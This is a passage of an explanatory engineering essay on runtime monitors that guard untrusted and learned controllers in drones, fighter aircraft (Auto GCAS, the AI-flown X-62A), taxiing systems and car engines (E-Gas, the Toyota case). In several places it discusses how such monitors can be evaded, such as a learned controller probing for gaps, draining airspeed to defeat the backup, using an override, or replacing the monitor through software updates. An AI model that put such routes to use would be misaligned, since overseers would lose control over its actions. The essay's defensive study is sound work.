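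These trials are good evidence for isolation because the attackers already controlled software on the same computer as the parts they wanted to reach. But a failed attack shows only that this team did not find a way through in the time it had. The same limit applies to a 2021 test at the DEF CON security conference, where DARPA invited hackers to steal a drone and nobody compromised its seL4-based system.

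Isolation also does not guarantee that data sent over an authorised channel is correct. The Little Bird's camera can lock on to a point on the ground and send its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that point. If an attacker controls the camera and sends false coordinates, seL4 will still deliver them. A separate monitor has to check whether the resulting flight path is safe. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) combines isolation and monitoring by running monitors on seL4 and adding them to existing drones.

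### Giving the monitor its own processor

If the monitor runs on its own chip, the controller cannot take the monitor's processor time or write directly to its memory. A separate chip does not prevent random hardware faults, and the seL4 proofs do not cover them either.

Many safety chips deal with these faults by running two cores in lockstep. Suppose the monitor reads a speed of 20 m/s, which is 10100 in binary, and radiation flips the first bit in one core. That core now has 00100, or 4 m/s, and would allow the machine to accelerate. The other core still has 20 m/s, so the two outputs differ, and a comparison circuit raises an error. Designers often run the second core a few clock cycles behind the first, so that a brief disturbance hits the two at different points in the program.

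The comparison shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so the usual response is to stop or restart the chip. A machine with no safe state needs another chip to take over, or a third core so that the two that agree can outvote the faulty one.

Lockstep does not protect the monitor from the controller. If both programs run on the same pair of cores and the controller overwrites the monitor, both cores carry out the same write, so their results match and lockstep detects no error.

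The monitor can also be a circuit. In early Simplex designs, the controller, the backup and the switching logic were all programs on one operating system, so a crash of that system could stop all three. *System-Level Simplex* moves the backup and the switching logic to an FPGA and leaves only the controller on the main processor. Even an attacker with full administrator rights on the main processor cannot change the monitor.

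Mohan and colleagues wanted to protect industrial plants from malware like Stuxnet, which reprogrammed the logic controllers that set the speed of electric motors. The motors normally ran at 807 to 1,210 Hz. In one instance, Stuxnet set the frequency to 1,410 Hz and then to 2 Hz. A circuit between the controller and the motor could check commands against the normal range and block both of these. However, Stuxnet also showed the operators normal readings, so the circuit must measure the motor's speed itself rather than rely on the controller's reports.

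Their design also times the controller's program. If an attacker adds code, the program usually takes longer, and the FPGA switches to the backup. In a test with an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller has to keep upright, the prototype detected differences of only 0.6 microseconds. This works because a traditional control program takes almost the same time on every run. The running time of a large neural network on a graphics processor varies far more, so a monitor for a learned controller would have to rely mostly on the physical limits.

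### Restarting from read-only memory

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that runs everything on one processor without a verified operating system. When something goes wrong, the whole computer restarts and reloads all its software from memory that no program can change.

In every control cycle, the programs run in a fixed order:

1. The backup calculates a safe command and places it in the actuator's buffer.
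2. The main controller calculates its own command.
3. The switching logic checks the main controller's command and, if it is safe, puts it in place of the backup's.

If the main controller hangs, the backup's command is already in the buffer. If the backup fails to finish on time, a *watchdog* restarts the computer. The watchdog is a hardware timer that triggers a restart unless it is reset regularly, which a small program does only after confirming that the critical tasks have finished. A separate clock and a small permanent memory record when each task last finished, so that after a restart the computer can determine which tasks to repeat.

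The machine keeps moving during the restart, so the processor needs enough spare time to catch up. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks that need 1 unit of time in every 3, 2 in every 8 and 4 in every 22. The tasks use about 77% of the processor and always finish on time when there are no restarts. A restart at the wrong moment makes one of them miss its deadline, even if the restart itself takes no time.

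The method guards against crashes much better than against attacks. Abdi and colleagues assume that a fault can stop the backup or the switching logic but cannot change what either one calculates. An attacker who changed a limit in the switching logic but left everything running on time would not trigger the watchdog. Regular restarts would remove the change, but the attacker could make it again.

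### How much each design has to trust

The table lists what each design adds to the trusted computing base, besides the monitor, the backup and their sensors and hardware.

| Design | Additional trusted parts | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on Linux | the whole kernel | tens of millions of lines |
| Monitor on seL4 | assembly code, startup code, system setup and devices that write to memory | about 1,500 unproved lines, plus the setup and devices; about 10,000 more lines have a proof |
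| Monitor alone on a lockstep chip | startup code, comparison circuit | no shared operating system |
| Monitor on an FPGA | the tools that turn the design into a circuit | no operating system; the RTLola monitors for superARTIS stored under 5,000 bits |
| Restart-based design | watchdog, clock, read-only memory, restart and timing programs | an unverified operating system, trusted not to alter the critical tasks |

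The restart-based design needs the least extra hardware, but its assumption about the operating system is hard to justify if an attacker may be involved. A separate chip or FPGA needs the fewest assumptions about software, so it is the better choice where its cost and weight are acceptable. The car industry's three-level monitoring also uses a separate chip for its final check. seL4 is most useful where a second chip is impractical or the monitor needs more computing power than a small chip has.

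### What separate chips still share

Even on separate chips, the monitor and the controller often use the same sensors. If both read the same speed sensor, a fault or deliberate tampering misleads both. A second sensor of the same type helps if one breaks, but not if fog or dirt blinds both. It is safer to measure speed in two different ways, for example with a wheel sensor and radar.

The controller and its monitor may also share a power supply. If the controller starts all of a robot's motors at once, the battery voltage can fall far enough to restart the monitor's chip. A separate voltage regulator with some stored energy helps the monitor keep running through short drops. For longer power failures, the robot needs spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power is lost, but a drone has no equivalent.

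The watchdog needs its own clock. If a shared clock slows to half speed, a check that should run every 10 milliseconds runs every 20. The monitor cannot detect this with its own timer, which has slowed down too. Comparing two lockstep cores on the same clock doesn't reveal the slowdown either, because their outputs still match.

The update connection is the hardest to remove. If the main computer can install new software on the monitor's chip, an attacker who controls the main computer may be able to replace the monitor. Mohan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that updates are rare and that trusted engineers carry them all out in person. That was reasonable for an industrial plant in 2012, but manufacturers now update cars and robots over the internet.

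A digital signature on each update stops the main computer from installing its own program, but the signing key and the code that checks the signature become part of the trusted computing base. Read-only memory removes the risk of remote changes. If someone later finds an error in the monitor, though, a technician has to visit every machine to replace the chip.

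## How have simple monitors performed in aircraft?

Since late 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a program that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the untrusted controller is a human pilot.

### How Auto GCAS works

Auto GCAS guards against crashes of working aircraft, which can happen when the pilot passes out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up or concentrates too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the system has to fly the recovery itself.

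According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin and NASA, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. It simulates a recovery, like the backup manoeuvres described earlier, and compares the predicted path with the ground. At the last moment when a recovery would still work, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

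The simplified F-16 model that Singletary and colleagues use gives a rough idea of how early that moment comes. With the wings level, an aircraft at speed $V$ that pulls $n$ g reduces its dive angle $\gamma$ at the rate $\frac{g}{V}(n - \cos\gamma)$. Meanwhile, it loses height at the rate $V \sin\gamma$. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating until the aircraft is level gives the height lost in the pull-up:

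$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}$$

In a 60° dive at 200 m/s, an aircraft loses about 480 metres of altitude during a 5 g pull-up. If it first needs one second to roll upright, it loses another 173 metres, so the recovery has to start about 650 metres above the ground. Pilots consider an intervention a nuisance if it comes more than 1.5 seconds too early, and this dive covers 260 metres of altitude in that time. Auto GCAS should therefore start the recovery between about 650 and 910 metres above the ground.

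The developers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that endangered them or kept interrupting them. The developers therefore accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes, for instance when its own equipment is faulty.

### The record of Auto GCAS

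AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither organisation dates its count, so the current total may be higher. Both counts have one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one F-16 carried two people.

One of the survivors was a trainee from an allied country who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. His F-16 was diving towards the ground when Auto GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up. He came round during the recovery and pulled up harder. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes the trainee's later visit to the squadron that had tested the system.

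Cases like this are strong evidence that the system prevents crashes, because an F-16 diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. They don't show how many crashes it failed to prevent or how often it intervened unnecessarily. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the ground collisions that cause most F-16 deaths, but a count of successes isn't enough to confirm that figure.

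Auto GCAS entered service after nearly three decades of research. Air Combat Command reports that a researcher named Mapes helped persuade the Air Force by calculating that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 in aircraft costs. The F-35 has carried it since 2019.

Auto GCAS also has an override, so it does not meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. The override makes sense for a human pilot, who may know that the map is wrong. An engineer who replaced the pilot with a learned controller would have to prevent the controller from using the override.

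### AI pilots under a safety system from the 1990s

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to test experimental flight controls. From December 2022, machine-learning agents flew it in a programme run by the Air Force and DARPA. In September 2023, one of them flew a practice dogfight against a human pilot in another aircraft. More recently, AI aboard the X-62A evaded a simulated missile, according to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026).

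The aircraft received new computers for machine learning in 2022, but its engineers left the old safety system unchanged. The Air Current reports that this system, proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" switches off the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things still seem to be going wrong at first, then slowly improve. He also said the school classed every AI test flight as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

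This is the clearest case so far of an old, simple check working with a new AI controller. The trips respond only to what the aircraft does, so the Air Force could fly a controller that Gray called "completely unproven" in a real fighter without verifying the controller first.

The backup in the X-62A flights, however, was a human safety pilot. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, explain that experiments on the X-62A have to stay within a smaller range of conditions than an F-16 can handle. This margin gives the pilot room to recover after a trip. An aircraft without a pilot would need an automatic backup that could recover from every state in which a trip might occur, and the X-62A flights did not test one.

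The trips also do not cover every danger. Hobbs and colleagues analysed a proposed test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another one. They added a separate monitor to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its permitted area, with the safety trips as a second layer and the pilot as the last. The added monitor would choose the command closest to the network's that satisfies every safety constraint:

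$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } i$$

Each constraint $BC_i$ limits how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary, and the limit gets stricter as the aircraft gets closer. If the limit is a tenth of the remaining distance per second, the aircraft may approach at 100 m/s when it is 1,000 metres away, but at only 10 m/s when it is 100 metres away. It can meet the stricter limit by turning until it flies almost parallel to the boundary.

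### Blending the pilot with the backup

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tried a different kind of monitor on the X-62A. Their system, Guardrails, gradually mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin along the predicted backup manoeuvre, and $\beta$ determines how close to a limit the aircraft gets before the backup starts to affect the command. When $h$ reaches zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup can keep the aircraft safe from there, so the mixed command can too.

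Suppose the pilot pushes the nose down near the altitude floor, asking for 0.5 g, while the backup asks for 1.5 g. In straight and level flight the load is 1 g, and a higher load curves the path upwards. With $\beta = 0.01$ per foot, the command changes as follows:

| Predicted margin | Backup's share | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | 5% | 0.55 g |
| 100 feet | 37% | 0.87 g |
| 20 feet | 82% | 1.32 g |
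| 0 feet | 100% | 1.50 g |

The real backup was a level 180-degree turn. It takes the aircraft away from a boundary ahead and, by holding altitude, keeps it between the floor and the ceiling. To hold altitude at a bank angle $\phi$, an aircraft must pull $1/\cos\phi$ g, which is 2 g at 60° and 3.9 g at 75°. The steepest bank in the tests was 75°, which kept the aircraft just within the team's 4 g limit.

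The team made five flights covering 14 planned test scenarios. In one, with a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. The pilot kept partial control throughout and regained most of it soon after turning away from a limit. In a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the floor, the boundary and the load limit. Guardrails held the floor and the boundary, even when this meant rolling the aircraft the opposite way to the pilot's command.

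Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails kept the *commanded* load within the limit. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only a simplified model, and the real aircraft overshot the command because its actuators behave in a more complicated way. A margin of a few tenths of a g would probably have kept the measured load within the limit.

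Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed gently as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more control would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

A human pilot flew all these tests, although the X-62A can also fly under AI control. A pilot trying to break the limits is a harder test than normal flying, but a person can try only a limited number of things in a few minutes. A learned controller could change its commands much faster and might find weaknesses that the pilot missed. Airspeed is one possible weakness, because the model leaves out changes in speed and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. In a 3.9 g turn, an aircraft stalls at about twice its normal stalling speed, so a controller that first slowed the aircraft down could leave it unable to fly the backup turn. Singletary and colleagues suggest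 adding limits on pitch and on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing, to help prevent such losses of speed.

### When the protection causes the accident

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down, then did so again a few minutes later. The pilots had not commanded either movement. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 of the injured people were seriously hurt.

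The A330's flight computers protect against stalling by lowering the nose when the angle of attack gets too high. Three units supply the computers with this angle. On Flight 72, one of the units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The investigators concluded that it had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, so the computers could receive an altitude, for example, labelled as an angle.

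The computers had a rule for dealing with bad readings:

1. Normally, they used the average of the readings from units 1 and 2.
2. If either reading differed too much from the median of all three, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. After that, they went back to the current readings.

A single short spike did no harm because it ended before the 1.2 seconds had passed. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it. For example, if the true angle is 2° and the false one is 50°, the average is 26°, and lowering the nose is the correct response to that reading.

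The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had made an A330 or the related A340 pitch down. No flight-test programme lasts nearly that long, so testing was very unlikely to reveal the flaw. A computer search through possible sequences of faults might have found it, but only if someone had thought to include repeated spikes from a single unit. Airbus later redesigned the rule.

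Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues use a hazard analysis method that treats an action as unsafe if it is taken in the wrong situation, is not taken when needed, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or ends too soon. Flight 72 was an example of the first kind, because a safety function intervened while the aircraft was flying normally. Designers of monitors worry most about interventions that are missing or late.

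ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard for runtime assurance, addresses this problem with an *input manager*, which checks data before the monitor uses it. One check compares independent measurements with each other, using known models of how they should behave. Such a check could have rejected the spikes, because an A330 in steady cruise cannot go from an angle of attack of 2° to 50° in a fraction of a second while its pitch and load stay the same.

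It is less clear what the monitor should do after rejecting its data. When Auto GCAS finds a fault, it leaves the pilot flying the aircraft. If a monitor for a learned controller did the same, it would leave the aircraft under the control of the component it is meant to guard against. The monitor therefore needs another source of data or a backup that can work without the faulty sensor.

### Can the monitor be simpler than the network?

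The avionics company Collins Aerospace built a taxiing demonstration with several such sources. As Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes it, a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway or runway, and this estimate guides the steering. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance in other ways:

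- One uses speed measurements from GPS. The system prefers this monitor because of its high performance.
- Another finds the centre line in camera images with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can also correct the GPS monitor's position.
- The last one works out the position from measured acceleration, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it only if the other two are unavailable.

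The system predicts how far the aircraft could stray from the line and commands it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This avoids many unnecessary halts on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard.

Collins deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer in the afternoon, when the light is different. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer describes individual runs but gives no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

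Cofer explains the need for such monitors with DO-178C, the current version of the avionics software standard. Developers have to show that their software does what its requirements state and nothing else. They write tests for each requirement and then look for code that the tests never ran, which could do something unintended. Looking for untested code doesn't work for a neural network, because it runs largely the same code for every image. Its unintended behavior comes from millions of learned numbers, none of which an engineer can trace to a requirement. With monitors around the network, this behavior is acceptable as long as it cannot endanger the aircraft.

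Cofer also points out that engineers may not be able to define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing, they probably can, because the monitor needs only a position and a stopping distance, and the backup can brake.

Even here, the simple monitors have gaps. The image-based monitor depends on a camera, as the network does, so fog could blind both. The acceleration-based monitor drifts, like the position estimate in the superARTIS example. The same error of 0.01 m/s² adds up to 18 metres in a minute, about the width of a taxiway, so the aircraft would have to stop well before then. The network is most useful in conditions where conventional programs are worse than it is at finding the centre line, but that is also where they are least able to check it.

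Flight is harder because an aircraft in the air cannot stop. Collins planned to move on to collision avoidance and then to decisions to abort a landing or take-off. During take-off, for example, braking is the safe choice at low speed, but beyond a certain speed the aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway and has to take off. The monitor has to detect whether the aircraft has passed that speed, and the backup has to be able to fly.

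### What the rules allow

ASTM's active standard, F3269-21, is the closest thing aviation has to an official description of the Simplex architecture. The input manager, monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level determined by a safety assessment. The main controller does not have to meet any conventional software standard. It can be a neural network or a part from the car industry, and its developers can update it after certification with few changes to the approval.

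The standard counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the danger and the backup can deal with it. It allows a human to be either the untrusted controller, like the pilot under Auto GCAS, or the backup, like the safety pilot in the X-62A. It does not address the integration of hardware and software, so engineers have to use other standards to show that the controller cannot interfere with the monitor. Complying with the standard also does not give an aircraft permission to fly. When ASTM wrote it, aviation authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such controllers.

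The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now writing rules for the learned components themselves. EASA (2026) divides aviation AI into four levels. Level 0 only gathers and analyses information, Level 1 assists people, Level 2 makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. The agency published its first proposed AI regulation in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that a second will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

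Since 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for developing machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The target is now 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

| Document | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | monitors and backups around unverified controllers | active since 2021 |
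| EASA's first proposed regulation | AI that assists or works with people | comments closed in March 2026; responses still pending in September |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning | draft; comments closed in August 2026 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | development of machine-learning components | draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| Supplement to ARP6983 / ED-324 | reinforcement learning | draft, due June 2027 |

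Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that aviation guidance is converging on a pattern in which an independent monitor checks the learned component against hard limits and a human supervises. They work for a company whose system follows this pattern. They acknowledge that the guidance documents do not form a single certification scheme.

The rules are least developed for the aircraft that would depend most on an automatic backup. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method proposed for the Have Leash network, appears only in the drafts. Level 3 also appears only in the drafts. At that level, EASA notes, the human user may be in another place or not present at all. If a safety monitor tripped on such an aircraft, there would be no pilot on board to take over.

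## How do control units in cars check complicated software?

In most modern cars, the accelerator pedal is connected to the engine electronically rather than by a cable. Sensors measure the pedal's position, an electronic control unit (ECU) works out how much torque (turning force) the driver wants, and a small motor opens the throttle, the flap that lets air into the engine. *Electronic Throttle Control* (Mauser and Thurner, 1999) explains that this gives the engine the right mixture of air and fuel at every moment, which saves fuel and reduces emissions. However, a software error in this system can make the car accelerate on its own.

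German car makers dealt with this danger by monitoring the engine software on three levels. *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) dates the design to the 1990s.

### The three levels of E-Gas

The design is called E-Gas, from the German for an electronic accelerator. Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler compared their engine monitors and found them almost identical, according to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's summary of the group's document. The carmakers agreed on a common standard that suppliers could use without worrying about patents.

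*EGAS Architecture Concept*, another engineer's guide, describes the levels:

- Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the pedal, calculates the torque and controls the air, fuel and ignition.
- Level 2 is a simpler program that checks the result of Level 1 and can trigger a shutdown.
- Level 3 checks the processor itself. A separate chip sends it test questions and can shut off the throttle without its help.

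Car makers rate hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). Of the group's four safety goals, only the one for unintended acceleration got an ASIL rating, which was B. The goals for missing acceleration, unintended deceleration and missing deceleration were rated QM. Because the group considered a loss of power much less dangerous than a surge, the monitor can cut the engine's power whenever it finds a serious fault, but the guidelines permit stopping the engine only if no milder response keeps the car controllable.

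### How Level 2 checks the torque

Early monitors compared the pedal's position with the throttle's and reported a fault if they differed too much. This check stopped working when engineers began to open the throttle for reasons other than the driver pressing the pedal. To heat a cold catalytic converter, for example, the engine takes in extra air and ignites the fuel late, so the throttle is wide open while the engine produces little torque.

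A Bosch patent, *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a motor vehicle*, describes a monitor that compares torques instead. The monitor looks up the highest torque allowed for the pedal position and engine speed. It then estimates the actual torque from the engine speed, the air intake and the ignition timing, and reports a fault if the estimate stays above the limit for a set time. The pedal has two sensors. In the preferred version, Level 1 uses one to control the engine and the monitor uses the other to find the limit.

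The following example uses invented numbers. The driver presses the pedal a fifth of the way down while the engine runs at 2,000 revolutions per minute. Level 1 should produce 80 newton-metres (Nm) of torque, and the table in Level 2 permits up to 110 Nm. Level 2 repeats its check every 40 milliseconds and cuts the fuel if the torque exceeds this limit five times in a row.

| Situation | Estimated torque | Level 2's response |
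|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 82 Nm | none |
| Heating the catalytic converter, throttle wide open | 85 Nm | none |
| Small error in Level 1 | 105 Nm | none |
| Large error in Level 1 | 230 Nm | cuts the fuel after 0.2 seconds |

In the last case, the engine produces 150 Nm too much. If the gears multiply torque by 8, the wheels have a radius of 0.3 metres and the car weighs 1,500 kg, the unwanted acceleration is

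$$\frac{150 \times 8}{0.3 \times 1500} \approx 2.7 \text{ m/s}^2$$

Over 0.2 seconds, this adds about 2 km/h to the car's speed, which a driver can easily correct. The small error in the third row goes undetected, but it adds only 0.4 m/s² of acceleration, so the driver can correct it by easing off the pedal.

Level 2 doesn't need to determine why Level 1 set a particular torque, so it can be much simpler than Level 1, and a different team can write it. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* explains that independent development is meant to keep the same design error from affecting both levels in the same way.

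### How Level 3 questions the processor

Levels 1 and 2 usually run on the same processor, so a hardware fault could corrupt the torque calculation and the check at the same time. Level 3 guards against this.

The simplest way to monitor a processor is a watchdog that checks for a regular signal from it. But a processor can keep sending the signal after an important program has stopped. The E-Gas chip therefore sends the processor test inputs, and the processor can return the correct results only if it runs the monitoring programs properly.

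Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chip sends question 5. Each part of Level 2 adds its own number to the answer as it runs: 3 for reading the pedal, 7 for estimating the torque and 12 for comparing it with the limit. The chip checks for an answer of 5 + 3 + 7 + 12 = 27. If a fault makes the processor skip the comparison, the answer is 15.

This shows that the programs ran, but not that they calculated correctly. The processor therefore also runs selected calculations on test data. For example, it might have to compare a torque of 150 Nm with a limit of 110 Nm and report a violation. *Method and device for monitoring a computing element in a motor vehicle* (Bederna, 2005), a patent for Bosch, describes how the monitoring chip compares such results with the expected ones bit by bit.

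*Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation into the State Space* (2015) describes a similar chip that opens an emergency switch if an answer is wrong, too late or too early. An early answer can mean that the processor skipped part of its work.

The chip needs no model of the engine to check a processor whose job it could never do. A list of 16 questions with 4-byte answers takes up 64 bytes. However, the check relies on Level 2 having the right rule. If the table in Level 2 wrongly permits 300 Nm, the processor will still answer every question correctly while the car surges forward.

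The emergency switch can also fail unnoticed, because it does nothing during normal driving. If it sticks closed, nobody finds out until the chip tries to cut the power. The E-Gas guidelines therefore require a test of the shutoff paths in every driving cycle.

### What gets past the three levels

Mauser and Thurner, who worked at Siemens, compared several throttle-control designs before they went into production. They divided the system into 40 parts with 72 ways of failing and calculated the effects of single faults and sequences of faults. Far fewer than 1% of single faults made the engine run away.

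Most of the remaining risk came from other ECUs. An automatic gearbox can request torque over the car's network, and so can the system that stops the wheels from dragging when the driver releases the pedal. The engine's ECU can't check whether such a request is justified. In the best design, false requests were the only single faults that led to a runaway.

The Bosch torque monitor has the same weakness. It has to permit extra torque when another system legitimately requests it, so a false request raises the limit along with the torque. The E-Gas guidelines make the sender responsible for the content of its messages. In practice, every ECU that can request torque becomes part of the trusted computing base.

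The next most important weakness was the converter that turns the pedal sensors' voltages into numbers. If both signals pass through one converter, one fault can distort both in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal it. In the best design, each processor had its own converter.

Mauser and Thurner assumed that the software was correct, so their figures cover only hardware faults. They list software faults as the main reason both processors might fail together, and recommend different designs for the two.

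Level 2 also gets harder to write as engines become more complicated. Bederna points out that every new function that affects power needs a matching check, while the number of independent sensors stays small. Engineers then have to widen the tolerances, so the monitor misses more faults. He proposes dropping Level 2 and having the chip test copies of the Level 1 programs directly. This saves work, but it detects only hardware faults, because a copy of a faulty program has the same fault. Bederna leaves software errors to reviews and simulation during development. Nobody can review a learned controller line by line, so dropping Level 2 would remove the most useful level for such a controller.

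Engineers have since applied E-Gas to other machines. Texas Instruments (2022) recommends it as a well-trusted design. The company suggests running Levels 1 and 2 on two different kinds of processing unit within one of its chips and using an external device for Level 3.

### The Toyota dispute

The best-known dispute about an engine monitor involved Toyota. In August 2009, a Lexus accelerated to more than 100 mph near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people inside. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled cars because of floor mats and sticking pedals, but many people suspected the electronics.

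The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked NASA to investigate unintended acceleration in Toyotas. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) covered software, electronics and electromagnetic interference. NASA found no electronic cause, but Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, announcing that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, stresses that NASA had limited time and information and did not clear the system.

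Toyota's ECU had a main processor and a second chip, the ESP-B2, which ran monitoring software from the supplier Denso. NASA did not receive the source code for that software, and Toyota didn't have it either. A Toyota witness said the company had not reviewed the chip's software design.

In October 2013, the dispute reached a jury in Oklahoma. Jean Bookout had crashed a 2005 Toyota Camry in 2007, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, had died. Software engineer Michael Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, presented the results of about 18 months of work on Toyota's code. Barr and Koopman both testified for the plaintiffs.

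#### How one dead task could hold the throttle open

The Camry's main processor ran 24 programs, or tasks. One of them, which the court called "Task X", read the pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle. Another, the motor control task, moved the throttle to that position. Barr described the following failure:

1. A hardware fault or software error changes a bit in the operating system's memory, and Task X stops running.
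2. The last throttle command stays in memory, and the motor control task keeps following it. The pedal no longer has any effect.
3. Most of the main processor's own safety functions do not respond, because they are part of Task X.
4. The watchdog does not respond either, because a hardware timer keeps resetting it even when Task X is dead.
5. The monitor chip sees a throttle that matches its command. It has no independent information about what the driver wants, so it finds nothing wrong.

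The chip had one check that could detect the failure. It compared the chip's own reading of the brake pedal with the main processor's reading, which stopped updating when Task X stopped running. But this worked only if the brake signal changed afterwards, so a driver who was already braking had to lift their foot completely off the pedal before the check would act, which is the opposite of what most people would do in a runaway car.

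Tests on real cars supported this account. In one, the cruise control was set to 68 mph when the task died, and the car accelerated past 90 mph. No safety function intervened during the 30 seconds of unintended acceleration. Barr also listed what happened when each of the 24 tasks died. For 15 of them, at least one test ended without any detection, and the watchdog detected the death of only one task.

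Barr argued that a simple rule in the monitor chip would have been enough: restart the main processor if the driver is braking and the throttle is not closing. The chip already had the signals, memory and computing time for this, so the rule would have added nothing to the cost of each car. The driver would barely have noticed the restart at speed.

Koopman also described a weakness that Mauser and Thurner had warned about in 1999. Both pedal signals entered the ECU through the same input block on the monitor chip, so a single fault there could distort both.

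#### Toyota's side

Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. Its software expert testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the safety functions would catch any realistic failure.

The claim of driver error had a long history. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* describes earlier investigations, including one of the Audi 5000 in the 1980s. Owners of that car reported unintended acceleration about 20 times as often as the average for all cars, and many said their brakes had failed at the same moment. Investigators found no combination of faults that could cause both problems and leave no trace, and concluded that the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Reports from car parks and driveways fell substantially after manufacturers added a lock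 that keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake.

The Bookout crash fits this pattern less well. Koopman mentions 150 feet of skid marks, which the plaintiffs took as a sign that Bookout had braked against an open throttle. Braking may not stop a car in that situation. If the driver pumps the brakes, they lose their vacuum assistance, and holding the car against a fully open throttle then takes an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal, up from 15 to 44 pounds.

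#### The verdict

The jury found against Toyota and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's estate. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages and continued to deny that its throttle system was flawed. It also agreed to pay owners $1.6 billion over the lost value of their cars, without accepting the claims. A separate $1.2 billion fine was for concealing problems with floor mats and sticking pedals, not with software.

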